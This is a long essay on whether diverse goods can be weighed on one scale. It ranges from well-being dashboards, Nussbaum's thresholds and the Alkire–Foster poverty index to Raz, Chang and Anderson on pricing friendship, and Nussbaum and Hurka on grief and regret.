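A dashboard reports each good separately and doesn't add them up. The Office for National Statistics uses ten headings, including health, relationships, education and the environment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses eleven dimensions for present well-being and four kinds of resources for the future. Its guidelines on subjective well-being, updated in 2025, also separate satisfaction with life, everyday feelings and the sense that life is worthwhile. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments at the United Nations agreed to ask an expert group for a limited number of indicators to complement gross domestic product.

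A dashboard presents indicators without setting explicit trade-off rates between them. In HM Treasury's description of the British dashboard, crime and access to nature both come under "Where we live". If crime rose while access to nature improved, we couldn't judge from the heading alone whether the place had got better. Someone also has to choose the indicators, and whatever they leave out gets no weight.

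Officials still have to decide whether to pay for benefits they can't price. The Treasury gives the invented example of a flood barrier that would cost £1.2 million more if people could walk and cycle along it. The path would benefit 20,000 to 22,000 people, but there isn't enough evidence to put a price on this. Ministers see the extra cost next to a description of the benefits. If they pay for the path, they imply that it is worth at least £55 to £60 per person over 20 years. They don't have to say how much more it is worth, or use the same rate for the next barrier.

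HM Treasury now recommends a similar layout for spending decisions generally. A summary table shows costs and benefits in pounds alongside the effects that have no price, the risks, the cost to the public sector, and who gains or loses. The Treasury warns that a single summary figure is not enough, and tells officials not to reject a project merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a fixed number.

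The warning responds to what officials had been doing. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists a continued over-emphasis on benefit–cost ratios among the problems to fix. This is good evidence that giving a good its own column may not stop officials from neglecting it when another column contains a convenient number.

### Thresholds

Nussbaum argues that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. If a government lets some citizens fall below the threshold for health, it can't excuse this by pointing to their excellent schools.

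Nussbaum's list of thresholds does more than a dashboard to keep losses visible, because a shortfall remains an injustice even when the government has chosen the best available option. But a poor country may be unable to bring everyone up to every threshold at once. Its government then needs priorities, and the list doesn't supply them. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic and asks what would make them unnecessary in future. That question is useful for long-term planning, but less helpful to a minister who has to divide this year's budget between clinics and schools.

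Nussbaum leaves each country to set its own thresholds through its political institutions. This also involves some weighing, because a parliament that raises the minimum from six years of schooling to nine has less money to raise the minimum for health. Above the thresholds, her list gives little guidance about which improvements matter more.

Critics also object to having a list at all. Lisowska reports in *How to Taste Diversity* that they worry any definite list, however general, may exclude legitimate claims. She defends Nussbaum by pointing to the theory of practical reasoning behind the list, which lets judgments about particular cases revise general principles. A decision about what we owe a friend, for example, might change our idea of friendship. This makes the list easier to correct, provided whoever applies it has the authority to change it.

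### Counting deprivations

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that turns minimum standards into an index. The best-known version, the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, scores each household on ten standards: two for health, two for education and six for living conditions. Each group has a third of the weight, so failing a standard for health or education adds 1/6 to a household's score and failing one for living conditions adds 1/18. A household whose score reaches 1/3 counts as poor.

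Suppose a family has a malnourished member, cooks with wood and lacks adequate sanitation. Its score is 3/18 + 1/18 + 1/18 = 5/18, so it doesn't count as poor, and the index leaves out all three problems. If the family also has no electricity, its score rises to 6/18 and it counts as poor. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score. If 4 of 10 households of equal size are poor and each scores 9/18, the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

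Now suppose that all four poor households get electricity, but one of them takes its children out of school. Electricity removes 4/18 from their combined scores and the missed schooling adds 3/18, so the index improves from 0.200 to about 0.194. But unlike the HDI, the index is built from a list of each household's deprivations, so an analyst can break it down and find that school attendance has become worse. The method also needs only a yes or no for each standard, so it avoids treating ranks as quantities, but it doesn't count improvements beyond the minimum.

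The weights are as hard to defend as those in the HDI. Ravallion objected that a child's death counts the same as a dirt floor, a wood fire and a lack of basic possessions combined. Alkire and Foster reply that their weights are open value judgments that the public can debate, and that analysts can test whether a ranking of countries holds under other weights. Such tests can show that a particular ranking doesn't depend on the exact weights, but they don't make it more acceptable to equate a child's death with those three deprivations.

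### Asking people for the weights

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and their colleagues prefer to take the weights from the public. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), they compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects and less of others. The researchers can estimate each aspect's weight from these choices, such as when people give up a little health for more time with their families.

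Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did family, health, security, freedom and moral values. This is evidence against using satisfaction alone to measure welfare, since people seem ready to give up some of it for other things. A defender of the WELLBY could reply that people often mispredict what will satisfy them. But that explains their choices only if they were seeking satisfaction, and some of them may have wanted to be better people instead.

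A person may have no exact trade-off rate, and the method can't easily represent this. The woman choosing between teaching and banking accepted any weight on meaning from 0.4 to 0.6. If she answered enough of these questions, her choices might fit a weight of 0.5 on average, and a statistician would treat the variation as noise. The index would then contain a precise rate that she doesn't hold. Averaging over thousands of people also hides disagreement between those who put family first and those who put freedom first.

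These designs give different results on the tests of preservation from the beginning of the report. For the third test (whether people go on valuing each good for its own sake), shown in the last column, we imagine someone who takes the design as a complete account of what matters.

| Design | Are the goods distinguishable? | Does a loss stay visible when another good gains? | How a believer would see each good |
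|---|---|---|---|
| WELLBY | Not in the total | No | As a source of satisfaction |
| QALY with severity weights | In the questionnaire, but not in the score | No, though the weight on severity is open | As health that people would give up years of life for |
| HDI | Only in its three parts | Not in the ranking | As a way to raise a country's score |
| Dashboard | Yes, if it has its own indicator | Yes, unless officials decide by one column | As one result among several |
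| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes, below the threshold | As something owed to every citizen |
| Alkire–Foster count | Yes, in the breakdown | In the breakdown, but only for poor households | As a minimum to reach |
| Survey-weighted index | In the survey, but not in the total | No | As something people would choose |

Nussbaum's list does best on the third test, because a citizen who accepted the list would think that health and friendship each matter in their own right. It is also the least useful to officials comparing policies.

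### Facts, values and agreement

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks that choices like these can't be left to technicians. Researchers can test the claim that unemployment lowers well-being only after deciding what counts as well-being, and that decision is partly about what is good for people. She calls such claims "mixed claims" because they are empirical but depend on a value judgment. Another example is the Treasury's assumption that a score of 1 out of 10 is as bad as being dead. It concerns which lives are worth living, although it appears in a technical annex as a step in a conversion.

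Alexandrova warns that researchers may introduce values into the science of well-being without noticing, or impose them on people who disagree, but she doesn't conclude that the science is merely opinion. She proposes that researchers state the value judgments in their measures, check whether these are controversial, and consult the people the research will affect. She and her colleague Mark Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship. People who had experienced hardship worked with the charity's staff and academics on an account of what it means to do well in that situation.

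This is a better way to choose weights than hiding them in a formula, and it might reveal goods that a national survey would miss. But the people consulted may still disagree, and someone then has to decide when to end the discussion. Measures that fit particular groups are also harder to compare. If lonely people and unemployed people each helped to write their own measure, each measure would probably suit its group better than the WELLBY does, but the Treasury would still have to choose between the befriending service and the training scheme.

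## Are some goods damaged by being weighed against others?

HM Treasury, in illustrative figures, values an improvement from moderate to mild loneliness at £9,100 a year. A critic might think this too low, or object to putting any price on it. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that part of being a friend or a spouse is refusing to put a price on the relationship. If he is right, people who would accept a price for a friendship or marriage don't have the kind of relationship they think they are pricing.

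Weighing a friendship against money can mean comparing them (judging which is better), pricing the friendship (finding a sum of money that would be exactly as good), or offering it for sale (being ready to give it up for money). A woman might think that £200,000 would do her exactly as much good as a certain friendship, but refuse the money because taking it would betray her friend. She has compared and priced the friendship without offering it for sale. Arguments against weighing goods often use our disgust at selling them to support a conclusion about comparing them.

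### Why friends refuse money

In Raz's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Raz thinks that most people would refuse such offers and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. He thinks that anyone who didn't respond this way would be incapable of friendship, and would have some other kind of relationship with the people she called her friends.

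According to the idea of constitutive incommensurability, in Raz's sense of the word, friendship can't be compared with money, and this is part of what friendship is. "Money" here means the ordinary things people buy with it, such as cars and cruises. If giving up a friend would get you a million dollars to pay for an operation to save your mother's life, you are choosing between your friend and your mother.

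Raz thinks social conventions determine what friendship requires. If Eve is depressed, for example, the conventions allow a friend to respond in various ways, but not to take advantage of her low spirits to get a favour. Conventions also give some acts a symbolic meaning, so that burning a flag expresses deep dissatisfaction with a country, and refusing the billionaire's money expresses respect for friendship.

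Symbolism explains why people object to some exchanges and not others. Many people move away from their friends for a better-paid job, and nobody is indignant at the suggestion that they might. Raz says that in such cases friendship and work are competing parts of a whole life, and people may decide how to balance them, although some balances still show a lack of loyalty. Chang describes the same pattern in other choices. Many people would refuse any amount of cash to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount to save a sailor trapped in a sunken submarine. Most would not accept a lump sum for exposure to a known carcinogen, but many accept higher wages for jobs that expose them to one.

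As Chang reconstructs the argument, Raz then asks what a friend must believe if her refusal is to express high regard for friendship. She can't believe that the friendship is worse than the money, or only equally good. If she thought it was better, she should be happy to spend money to acquire friends, and Raz thinks people refuse that exchange too. That leaves only the belief that friendship and money are incomparable.

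Raz accepts that, on this view, people who say that money is more important to them than friends are not mistaken, as long as they realise that this makes them incapable of having friends. Friendship and money may therefore be incomparable for one person and comparable for another.

### What a friend can believe

Suppose the billionaire offers Chang one dollar. If she judges that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar, this hardly shows that she isn't Eve's friend, since we would expect any real friend to make the same judgment.

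Chang also asks us to imagine someone who is asked, for the first time, whether friendship is comparable with money. Their answer might depend on how much philosophy they have read, and it would be absurd if answering yes showed that they had never had any friends. But being willing to actually trade a friend for a dollar would show that they don't know what it is to be a friend.

Incomparability is also a strange way to express high regard, because it doesn't favour either side. Calling friendship and money incomparable doesn't rank friendship higher, and someone who thinks that careers in law and music are incomparable isn't showing special respect for music. Chang suspects that the argument depends on a looser use of the word, as when we call a pianist's performance "incomparable" and mean that it is far better than others.

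The argument by elimination has a gap as well. Someone could rank avoiding any direct exchange first, friendship second and money third. She would then refuse both to sell friends and to buy them, although she thinks friendship is better than money. Raz considers this ranking and admits that it fits people's choices, but denies that it represents their actual values. If we thought friendship was better, he says, we would have to condemn people who give it up for money as acting against reason. He thinks most of us regard them more like people who neglect a talent for music because they have other goals.

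Chang replies that whether they are making a mistake depends on what else they have. It would be a mistake for someone who has the necessities of life, but no friends and no luxuries, to pursue luxuries if they were equally likely to succeed in getting either. But it might also be a mistake for someone with a large, loving family and few comforts to look for another friend. I think Chang is right about both cases. They also show that "friendship is better than money" is too general to be much use as advice.

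Chang also doubts that we refuse to buy friends on principle. Nobody can buy a friendship, because friendship grows out of real concern for the other person. But suppose a lonely man could give God his yacht in return for a shared history with a friend. Chang thinks he should accept. If she is right, people may refuse to pay for friends only because the purchase is impossible.

Even if friendship required people to believe in incomparability, that belief could be false. In her 1997 essay, Chang makes this point with an analogy borrowed from G. E. Moore. A person can't coherently think that one of their present beliefs is false, but it may still be false.

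The same essay is compatible with a weaker version of Raz's view, in which friends may owe it to each other to treat friendship and money as incomparable when someone makes an offer. If Chang had worked out what she could do with the million dollars, found that it wasn't quite enough, and then refused, Eve would have reason to feel hurt by how Chang reached her decision, even though the decision was right. But a duty not to calculate when someone offers money for a friendship doesn't extend to every comparison, and it is hard to see how it could apply to a Treasury official deciding whether to fund a befriending service.

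### Different ways of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that friendship and money are incomparable for everyone, including people who have no friends. As Chang explains Anderson's theory of value, something is good if it is rational to value it, and valuing it means having a favourable attitude towards it that survives reflection. These attitudes differ in kind, so we might love a mother, respect a colleague, feel awe at a painting and merely use a kettle. Anderson applies the same test to comparisons, arguing that if there is no good reason to compare the overall values of two goods, there is no truth about how they compare.

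Anderson says a comparison can be pointless because it is silly or boring, like ranking every work of art in the world. Chang answers that almost any comparison could become useful. For example, the judges of a young people's art contest might have to choose between a comic verse and some subway graffiti, based at least partly on artistic merit. Anderson also says it makes sense to leave some choices to whims and moods, such as what to do on a leisurely Sunday afternoon. Chang answers that even when you are free to choose a dessert on a whim, you can still have a reason to compare desserts, since you might also care which is more nutritious.

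These replies are effective against the claim that nobody could ever have a reason to compare two goods, but less effective against Anderson's observation about people who compare everything. Someone who ranked paintings all day might well become less able to enjoy them, which would count against the habit even if every ranking were correct.

Anderson's third reason for not comparing some goods is that they have such different roles in our thinking that comparing them makes no sense. She imagines a person who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. We would normally ask what she owes to each of them, not whether the mother's life or the friendship is more valuable. If their values were amounts of a single thing, she says, we would aim either to have as many mothers and friends as possible for as long as possible, or to feel the same attitude towards them in different degrees.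 But love for a mother differs from what we feel for friends in kind, not only in strength.

Anderson concludes that such goods have a "status", which requires us to give each its due, while other goods have only a "weight". Chang notes that Kant drew a similar distinction between things with dignity and things with a price. The social theorist Steven Lukes, who calls some goods sacred, gives the example of a monk who chooses celibacy. On Lukes's view, the monk is making a sacrifice that his way of life requires, not judging that celibacy is worth more than marriage.

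Chang thinks Anderson has shown only that some ways of comparing are wrong. A person can think her mother's life matters more than a friendship without believing that a common unit measures the value of both, without trying to maximise anything, and without judging her choice only by its consequences. The better of two things also doesn't have to contain more of some value. A painting by Monet has more artistic merit than a child's finger painting, but the merit differs in quality as well as amount.

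Anderson and Chang disagree partly about what counts as a comparison. Anderson says that we should ask what we owe to each person. Chang says that we are making a comparison when we judge that one option does more than another to fulfil our duties. Suppose the woman decides that she owes it to her mother to save her, even if that ends the friendship. She has compared two obligations, as Chang says. But she hasn't judged that her mother is a more valuable person than her friend, or that she loves her mother more, and these are the judgments Anderson most wanted to avoid. Their positions are therefore closer than the words "comparable" and "incomparable" suggest.

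### Can the law put a price on rights?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds a similar view and applies it to law and public policy. According to Chang, he argues that things we should value in different ways can't share a common measure. He says we can't precisely measure pristine beaches, loving relationships or civil rights in money, so cost–benefit analysis is the wrong method for them.

Chang gives examples of what would follow for governments if there were no unit for all values. A government considering new workplace safety rules couldn't measure the lives the rules would save against the cost of the equipment. A court couldn't measure a woman's right to control her own body by what the market pays for nine months as a surrogate mother. The surrogacy example seems more persuasive to me. The right protects a woman from being forced to carry a child, and the market price doesn't measure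 how bad that would be, only what it costs to persuade some women to do it for others.

The workplace example is harder, because the government has to set some rules, and any rules will leave some risk. Sunstein objects to measuring values precisely in money, which counts against pricing rather than comparing. Officials could still judge that a cheap guard on a dangerous saw is worth having, or that a very expensive device that prevents only very rare bruises is not. Chang suggests that even cost–benefit analysis might not need precise units, although it would still need comparisons.

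Officials might also use a price without claiming it is accurate. Chang finds a hint of this in Aristotle, who denied that money could truly measure all goods but thought an agreed unit of currency might be good enough for practical purposes. The Treasury could defend its £9,100 in this way, as a convention that helps officials treat similar schemes alike. Anderson could reply that a convention also expresses an attitude, and that we wouldn't accept a tariff for insulting our friends merely because someone called it convenient. But the Treasury's figure is how much the government would spend to relieve loneliness, not an offer to pay people for becoming lonely, and on Raz's account that difference matters a good deal.

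### Close friends and the butcher

Chang thinks that people who insist friendship can't be compared with money usually mean that friendship is much better. Anderson herself describes cases in which one good is on an altogether higher level than another. She says that we refuse to call the higher good "better" in these cases, but Chang thinks "better" is the right word.

Some friendships don't seem better than a large sum of money. The familiar explanation that any friendship beats any sum, just as Mill's judges put any amount of poetry before push-pin, is therefore too strong. Chang describes a friendship with her local butcher. They ask about each other's children, talk without much interest about the weather and politics, and feel slightly uncomfortable. The friendship is worth having, but it doesn't seem better than a million dollars' worth of things she could buy. Likewise, three more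 seconds of life may not be better than a lifetime of good food, and the freedom to drink cranberry juice in public may not be better than a billion dollars.

These cases also count against the idea that goods are incomparable simply because they are of different kinds. The butcher's friendship is the same kind of good as the friendship with Eve, and any two sums of money are also goods of the same kind. So if a difference in kind made comparison impossible, we couldn't say that a million dollars is better than the butcher's friendship, or that a close friendship is better than a stick of gum. Yet both judgments seem obvious.

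Chang therefore compares particular goods instead of whole kinds. One good is "emphatically better" than another if it would remain better however much we improved the other while keeping it the same kind of thing. For example, her friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than that sum and any larger one.

A formula can show how this differs from having a price. Suppose we give the friendship with Eve the number 10 and the butcher's friendship the number 1, and give *x* million dollars the number

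8*x* ÷ (1 + *x*).

A million dollars then gets 4, seven million gets 7 and a billion gets just under 8. No sum ever reaches 8, so the friendship with Eve is better than any amount of money and has no price, even though we can compare it with every sum. The butcher's friendship does have a price, about $143,000, which also scores 1. These scores, too, show only the order. Chang doesn't propose this formula or any other, and it makes the butcher's price look more exact than anyone's judgment is likely to be. But it shows that someone can rank friendship and money together and still consistently say that a close friend has no price.

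Donald Regan, who denies that any options are incomparable, draws a stronger conclusion from cases in which a good example of one kind is better than a poor example of another. We judge the million dollars better than the butcher's friendship even though it offers no company, so we can't explain the judgment by saying that the money has everything the friendship has and more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Regan uses an argument of this sort to claim that a common measure must lie behind such judgments.

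Chang's cases refute the view that friendship and money can never be compared, but they don't show that every friendship can be compared with every sum. We may be sure about Eve and a stick of gum, and about the butcher and a million dollars, but have no answer for an ordinary friendship and a moderate sum. In the same way, the woman choosing a career could rule out the office job without settling on one weight for meaning, but she still couldn't tell whether teaching or banking was better.

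### When refusing to choose is impossible

A person can send the billionaire away, but a hospital can't avoid deciding how to spend its budget. If it buys a scanner instead of hiring another night nurse, some patients will do better and others worse, whether or not the managers compared them. Parents can't avoid such choices either. They may say their child's safety has no price and still buy an ordinary car seat rather than one that costs three times as much and is very slightly safer, and we don't usually conclude that they don't love the child.

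Chang makes a similar point about an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day. The doctor hasn't got her values wrong if she works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Human life usually matters more than food, but what matters in her choice is a whole life with several goods in balance. Raz could accept this example, because the doctor isn't taking money to let anyone die. Her case resembles that of the friend who moves away for work.

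Anderson can also accept that hospitals must choose. She would deny only that they must do so by asking which patient or outcome has more value. A hospital might instead treat the most urgent cases first, or give everyone with the same need an equal chance. Such rules can express respect for patients better than a calculation would, and may also prevent managers from treating people as interchangeable. But somebody has to decide which rule is better, and this will involve comparing what each would do.

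Chang argues more generally that a reason can justify a choice only if it depends on a comparison. The fact that a dinner would be fun doesn't justify going if staying at home would be much more fun. She thinks duties work in the same way. If I have promised to attend both a friend's wedding and my uncle's funeral, my duty to keep promises can't justify going to the wedding if going to the funeral would fulfil it better.

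The philosopher Michael Stocker denies this and holds that a choice can be justified simply because the option is good, even if it isn't better than the alternative. This seems plausible for how I spend a free evening, since I don't owe anyone the best possible use of it, but less plausible for how a hospital spends its money. A patient who asks why the money went to someone else will not be satisfied to hear that helping the other person was good.

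But having a good reason for a choice doesn't always make it easy to live with. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother can save one of her two children, but only if she chooses which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as a dilemma in which the same moral consideration supports saving each child, so it doesn't depend on a conflict between different values. Henry Richardson nevertheless argues that it involves incommensurability, because parental love cherishes what is particular to each child. He thinks the choice is tragic because Sophie can't adequately represent both children's value on one scale. James Griffin would distinguish this from irreplaceability, which means only that nothing gained can replace what is lost. Either way, the terrible thing is that someone has forced Sophie to choose. If she could see that one child was more likely to survive the war, comparing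 their chances would not betray the other child.

In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001) studied how people choose between commodities, currencies and non-commodities. Commodities are things that people properly buy and sell, and currencies stand in for them. Non-commodities either can't change hands, like pain, or lose some of their value when traded, like friendship. Participants tended to choose non-commodities over commodities and currencies. They found choices between non-commodities and currencies the easiest, and Beattie and Barlas took this to show that people were following a rule instead of calculating a trade-off.

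Raz would expect people to use such a rule, but the results fit Chang's view just as well. If most of the non-commodities seemed far better than the sums on offer, people could have compared them and still chosen easily, as anyone would between Eve and a dollar. A better test would include trivial friendships and very large sums. If people were following a rule, they should refuse to give up a friendship with the butcher for a million dollars about as quickly as they would refuse to give up a close friend.

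The definition of non-commodities also assumes that friendship loses value when people trade it. Raz's theory suggests how this might happen. If conventions determine what friendship requires, those conventions would be different in a society where people regularly accepted money to leave their friends and nobody was indignant. Its members might still use the word "friend", but for relationships that we would call something else. To find out whether money or official prices can cause such a change, we would need to observe people before and after, as studies of fines and payments do.

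## Would people who believed all goods commensurable still love, grieve and regret?

Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse. A person who believed that every good is an amount of a single value would have no reason for indignation and would only need to ask whether the sum was large enough. Nussbaum thinks the belief would change people's emotions as well as their choices. In *Plato on Commensurability and Desire*, her half of a 1984 symposium with the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, she predicts that it would give love, fear and grief "an altogether different character" (quoted in the Diversity Reading List).

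Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emotions rest on beliefs about what is valuable. A woman who grieves for her husband believes that she has lost something of great value.
2. Love and grief rest on the further belief that nothing else could take the loved person's place.
3. According to the science of measurement, whatever makes a person valuable is an amount of one value, which other people and things also contain.
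4. An equal amount from somewhere else would therefore replace the person without loss.
5. Anyone who believed this through and through would no longer have the belief on which love and grief rest, so those emotions would disappear or turn into something else.
6. Akrasia would disappear too, because a worse option could no longer tempt us with anything that the better one lacked.

The first step is plausible for many emotions. If you are afraid of a snake and discover that it is rubber, your fear usually goes away. Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, goes further and argues that emotions are themselves a form of judgment, even though they can overwhelm us and often seem opposed to calculation. Some people do fear flying although they believe it is safe, but they usually regard their fear as a mistake. Someone who accepted the science of measurement and still wept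 at a funeral would have to regard the tears as a mistake too.

If we say that people believe in the science "through and through" only once they have stopped grieving, the fifth step is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how the belief affects people.

### An equal offer to a widow

Suppose Clara's husband Daniel has died, and Clara believes that every good is an amount of one value. She had expected his company to give her 40 units a year for another 20 years, or 800 units in all. She could now join an orchestra and make a new friend, which would also give her 800 units over the same period.

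Before the offer, Clara can be miserable, because she has lost a great deal and may never get it back. She can mind the upheaval, and she may lay two places at the table out of habit. But once she has joined the orchestra and made the friend, she can't think that her life lacks anything because Daniel isn't in it. She can remember him fondly, as she would a good holiday. If the offer were worth 900 units, she ought to be glad, on balance, that things had turned out as they did.

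The belief would also have affected their marriage. While Daniel was alive, the thought of losing him would have troubled Clara only to the extent that she doubted she could make up the lost value elsewhere.

So far Clara has counted only her own losses, but Daniel lost his future too. If she cares about everyone's welfare, she can be sorry for him as well as for herself. But suppose his death let doctors use his heart to save a stranger, whose extra years contain exactly as much value as Daniel's would have. If only the total matters, Clara has no reason to wish that Daniel had lived instead of the stranger.

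Clara would still have some of her emotions. In *Rational Self-Sufficiency and Greek Ethics*, a review of Nussbaum's *The Fragility of Goodness*, White (1988) points out that something can be good in all circumstances and still be easy to lose. Clara could lose nearly everything of value through illness or poverty, so she would have plenty to fear. But she would fear having too little of the one value rather than losing Daniel.

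### Learning to see one value everywhere

Plato describes how someone might come to see things as Clara does. In the *Symposium*, Socrates repeats what a priestess called Diotima taught him about love. Her pupil begins by loving one beautiful body. He notices that its beauty resembles that of other bodies, and decides it would be foolish not to regard the beauty of all bodies as one and the same. He then cares less about the first body. He goes on to the beauty of souls, laws and sciences, until he sees all beauty as a vast sea. The Greek word for "beautiful" here covers almost everything worth loving.

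Nussbaum, in *The speech of Alcibiades*, points out that the pupil decides to treat beautiful things that resemble each other as the same. Resemblance alone doesn't make them the same, just as my brother resembles me but is not me. The pupil does this partly to relieve a painful and excessive passion, and Nussbaum compares it to a therapy that makes "the irreplaceable replaceable". If one beautiful thing dies or rejects him, he has lost only a tiny part of the beauty available to him and hardly feels it.

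She asks us to imagine seriously that choosing between making love with someone and contemplating a mathematical proof is like choosing between *n* measures of water and *n* + 100. She can just about imagine regarding bodies, and perhaps souls, as interchangeable, but she can't imagine regarding people, laws and proofs as interchangeable with one another.

Nussbaum complains that some modern theorists in ethics and social choice present their proposals as "innocuous extensions of ordinary belief and practice". But Diotima's pupil needs a guide, a long training and a strong reason to give up his present loves, which suggests that adopting a single scale for all goods takes more than extending the way people already compare trains by journey time and flats by rent. On Nussbaum's reading, Plato knew that he was proposing to remake people, while the modern theorists don't realise that they are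 doing the same.

The complaint is a fair objection to anyone who says that rational people should see all goods as amounts of one thing and that doing so would leave their lives much as they are. It is a less fair objection to officials who use a common scale only at work, since using the scale doesn't require Diotima's training.

White objects that Nussbaum has misread Plato. He argues that Plato, in the *Protagoras*, claims people already deliberate by measuring pleasures and pains, and proposes only that they do so accurately. White also denies that the doctrine would make anyone's life more stable. A man who changes his plans every two minutes would not be weak-willed on Plato's account, because each change would count as a new belief about what is best, but he would be just as vulnerable to events as before.

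White's first objection is strong for the *Protagoras*, but Diotima plainly asks her pupil to see things in a new way. His second suggests that eliminating akrasia might be worth less than Plato hoped. Neither objection affects what Nussbaum says about modern theories, since a belief could change people whether or not Plato wanted it to.

### Choosing without a common measure

Nussbaum's alternative is Aristotle's view that no amount of other goods makes up for a life without friendship. Clara could therefore join the orchestra, love the music and still be right that it has not made up for the missing friendship.

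Nussbaum recognises that defenders of measurement have two questions about this. If I choose between two things without comparing amounts of anything, how is my choice different from a guess? And even if most people do choose this way, why shouldn't we develop a better way?

Aristotle answers the first question by arguing that choosing well depends on perception, his term for a trained sensitivity to the features that matter in a particular situation. He puts judgments about particular cases ahead of general rules, and thinks those judgments require emotion and imagination. Suppose you are leaving for a concert when a friend telephones. Your affection for him helps you notice that his voice is unsteady, and you remember that he hardly ever asks for help. The orchestra is playing the same programme tomorrow, and you decide to stay and talk to him. You can give reasons for this decision, and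 someone else can criticise it in a way they couldn't criticise a guess, perhaps by pointing out that he told you he wanted to be alone.

If friendship and music are different kinds of goods, a person who learns to see them as amounts of one thing understands them less well than before. Measuring them on one scale would make choices easier by ignoring some of the differences between them.

Aristotle's account is convincing for the telephone call, but less so for a health service that has to treat thousands of patients consistently. Its officials can't hear each patient's voice, and patients could reasonably complain if the outcome depended on which official judged their case. Nussbaum accepts that Aristotle's view is harder to recommend as a model for public choices than for personal ones.

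### Regret with only one value

Suppose you take the most pleasant holiday available and regret missing another that would have been almost as pleasant. Johnson (1996) explains that this is puzzling because, if it is rational only to choose what is best, you seem to regret not doing something irrational. One solution is that the other holiday offered a different kind of good, so it was better in one way though worse overall. But someone who believes in only one kind of good can't use this solution, so their regret would seem irrational.

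Nussbaum makes a similar claim about moral conflict. The New York Review of Books quotes her as saying that under the science of measurement, a person facing a hard choice is merely "giving up a smaller amount of the same thing". In Aeschylus's tragedy, Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter to fulfil his duty as commander of the expedition against Troy. If duty and fatherhood were amounts of one value, he could choose the larger and have nothing left to be troubled about.

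Hurka (1996) thinks this is a mistake, and that people can rationally regret giving up a lesser good of exactly the same kind as the greater one they chose. Hooker (1996) summarises Hurka's argument with two cases. In the first, you can give me either one pleasure or that pleasure and a second one. If you give me both, you have nothing to regret, because I still got the first pleasure. In the second, you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten units to another, and you choose the ten. The second person's ten units don't include the first person's five, so you can regret that the first person got nothing, even if you think pleasure is the only good.

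Hurka thinks the same is true of pleasures at different times, and of pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy. On his view, our feelings about goods should be in proportion to their value, so we should be pleased about the ten units and feel perhaps half as much regret about the five.

Michael Stocker had argued that regret of this sort requires several values. In his reply to Hurka, Stocker (1996) agrees that it would be rational to regret the five units, but only because each person matters separately. He compares the choice with seeing a film at one cinema when he could have had the same pleasure at another. He would have nothing to regret, although the two pleasures would have been distinct. He thinks that if it matters which person gets the pleasure but not which cinema provides it, we already recognise more than one value. He gives the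 example of a parent who has to spend most of his free time with a sick child and regrets neglecting the child's brother.

Hurka replies that a theory recognises only one value if it explains the goodness of all good things in the same way. A theory on which each person's pleasure is good simply because it is pleasure passes this test. He adds that if we call every theory that allows regret pluralist, the claim that only pluralists can allow regret becomes a tautology. Johnson, who thinks Stocker's argument is good, points out that it is also a problem for Hurka's own view that there are several kinds of good but not a great many. If regret always requires different kinds of good, a philosopher who regrets writing one paper instead of another must think that the two papers are different kinds of good, and we would end up with a kind for almost everything.

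Johnson also doubts that Hurka has explained why someone who values only pleasure should care whose pleasure is missing. If it matters because the person was a friend or deserved the pleasure, then friendship or justice seems to count as well. McIntyre (1996) asks a similar question about choosing between two books by Edith Wharton, a novel and a collection of short stories. You might choose the novel because it will give you more pleasure, and still miss the special pleasure of finishing a story at one sitting. It's hard to see why you would miss that feature unless you valued it in itself, in which case you seem to value something besides the amount of pleasure.

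Hurka seems right that a single kind of good leaves room for some regret. His two-person case is the strongest, because one person's loss clearly remains when another gains. This creates a problem for the fourth step of Nussbaum's argument. The stranger who received Daniel's heart may enjoy as much life as Daniel would have, but Daniel's own enjoyment is still lost, and Clara can be sorry about that. Agamemnon could likewise regret his daughter's death. But if he had correctly chosen the larger amount of good, he might find it hard to explain why he should also feel guilty.

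However, Clara's regret would be an odd sort of grief. If she followed only Hurka's rule about proportion, she would be as pleased about the stranger's survival as she was sorry about Daniel's death. She would also have equal reason to regret the death of any other man who had lost as much, since her years with Daniel would give her no special reason to mourn him. Her case supports Nussbaum's claim that the belief would alter grief, even if it counts against the stronger claim that nothing would be left to regret.

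Hooker reports that Hurka also rejects Nussbaum's claim that akrasia requires more than one kind of good. Hurka's argument seems to extend naturally to this case. If two pleasures feel different, the smaller one may still attract someone who has judged the other greater. Akrasia would be impossible only if people were moved by nothing except the amount of pleasure.

### A standard that stays in the background

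Nussbaum's argument can also be resisted by separating the standard people accept from the thoughts on which they act. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) begins with a case that seems to support Nussbaum. John is very attentive to his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help others when they are well placed to do so, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone, and that his affection for her makes it no great burden. Even if all of this is true, Anne might be hurt by it, because she might have hoped that being Anne was enough reason for him to care for her.

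Railton tells a similar story about Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen says Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, and that she would expect the same in return. Helen is thinking about duty and fairness, not amounts of anything, yet Lisa may find her answer chilling. So believing in a single measure of value is only one way people can become distant from those they love.

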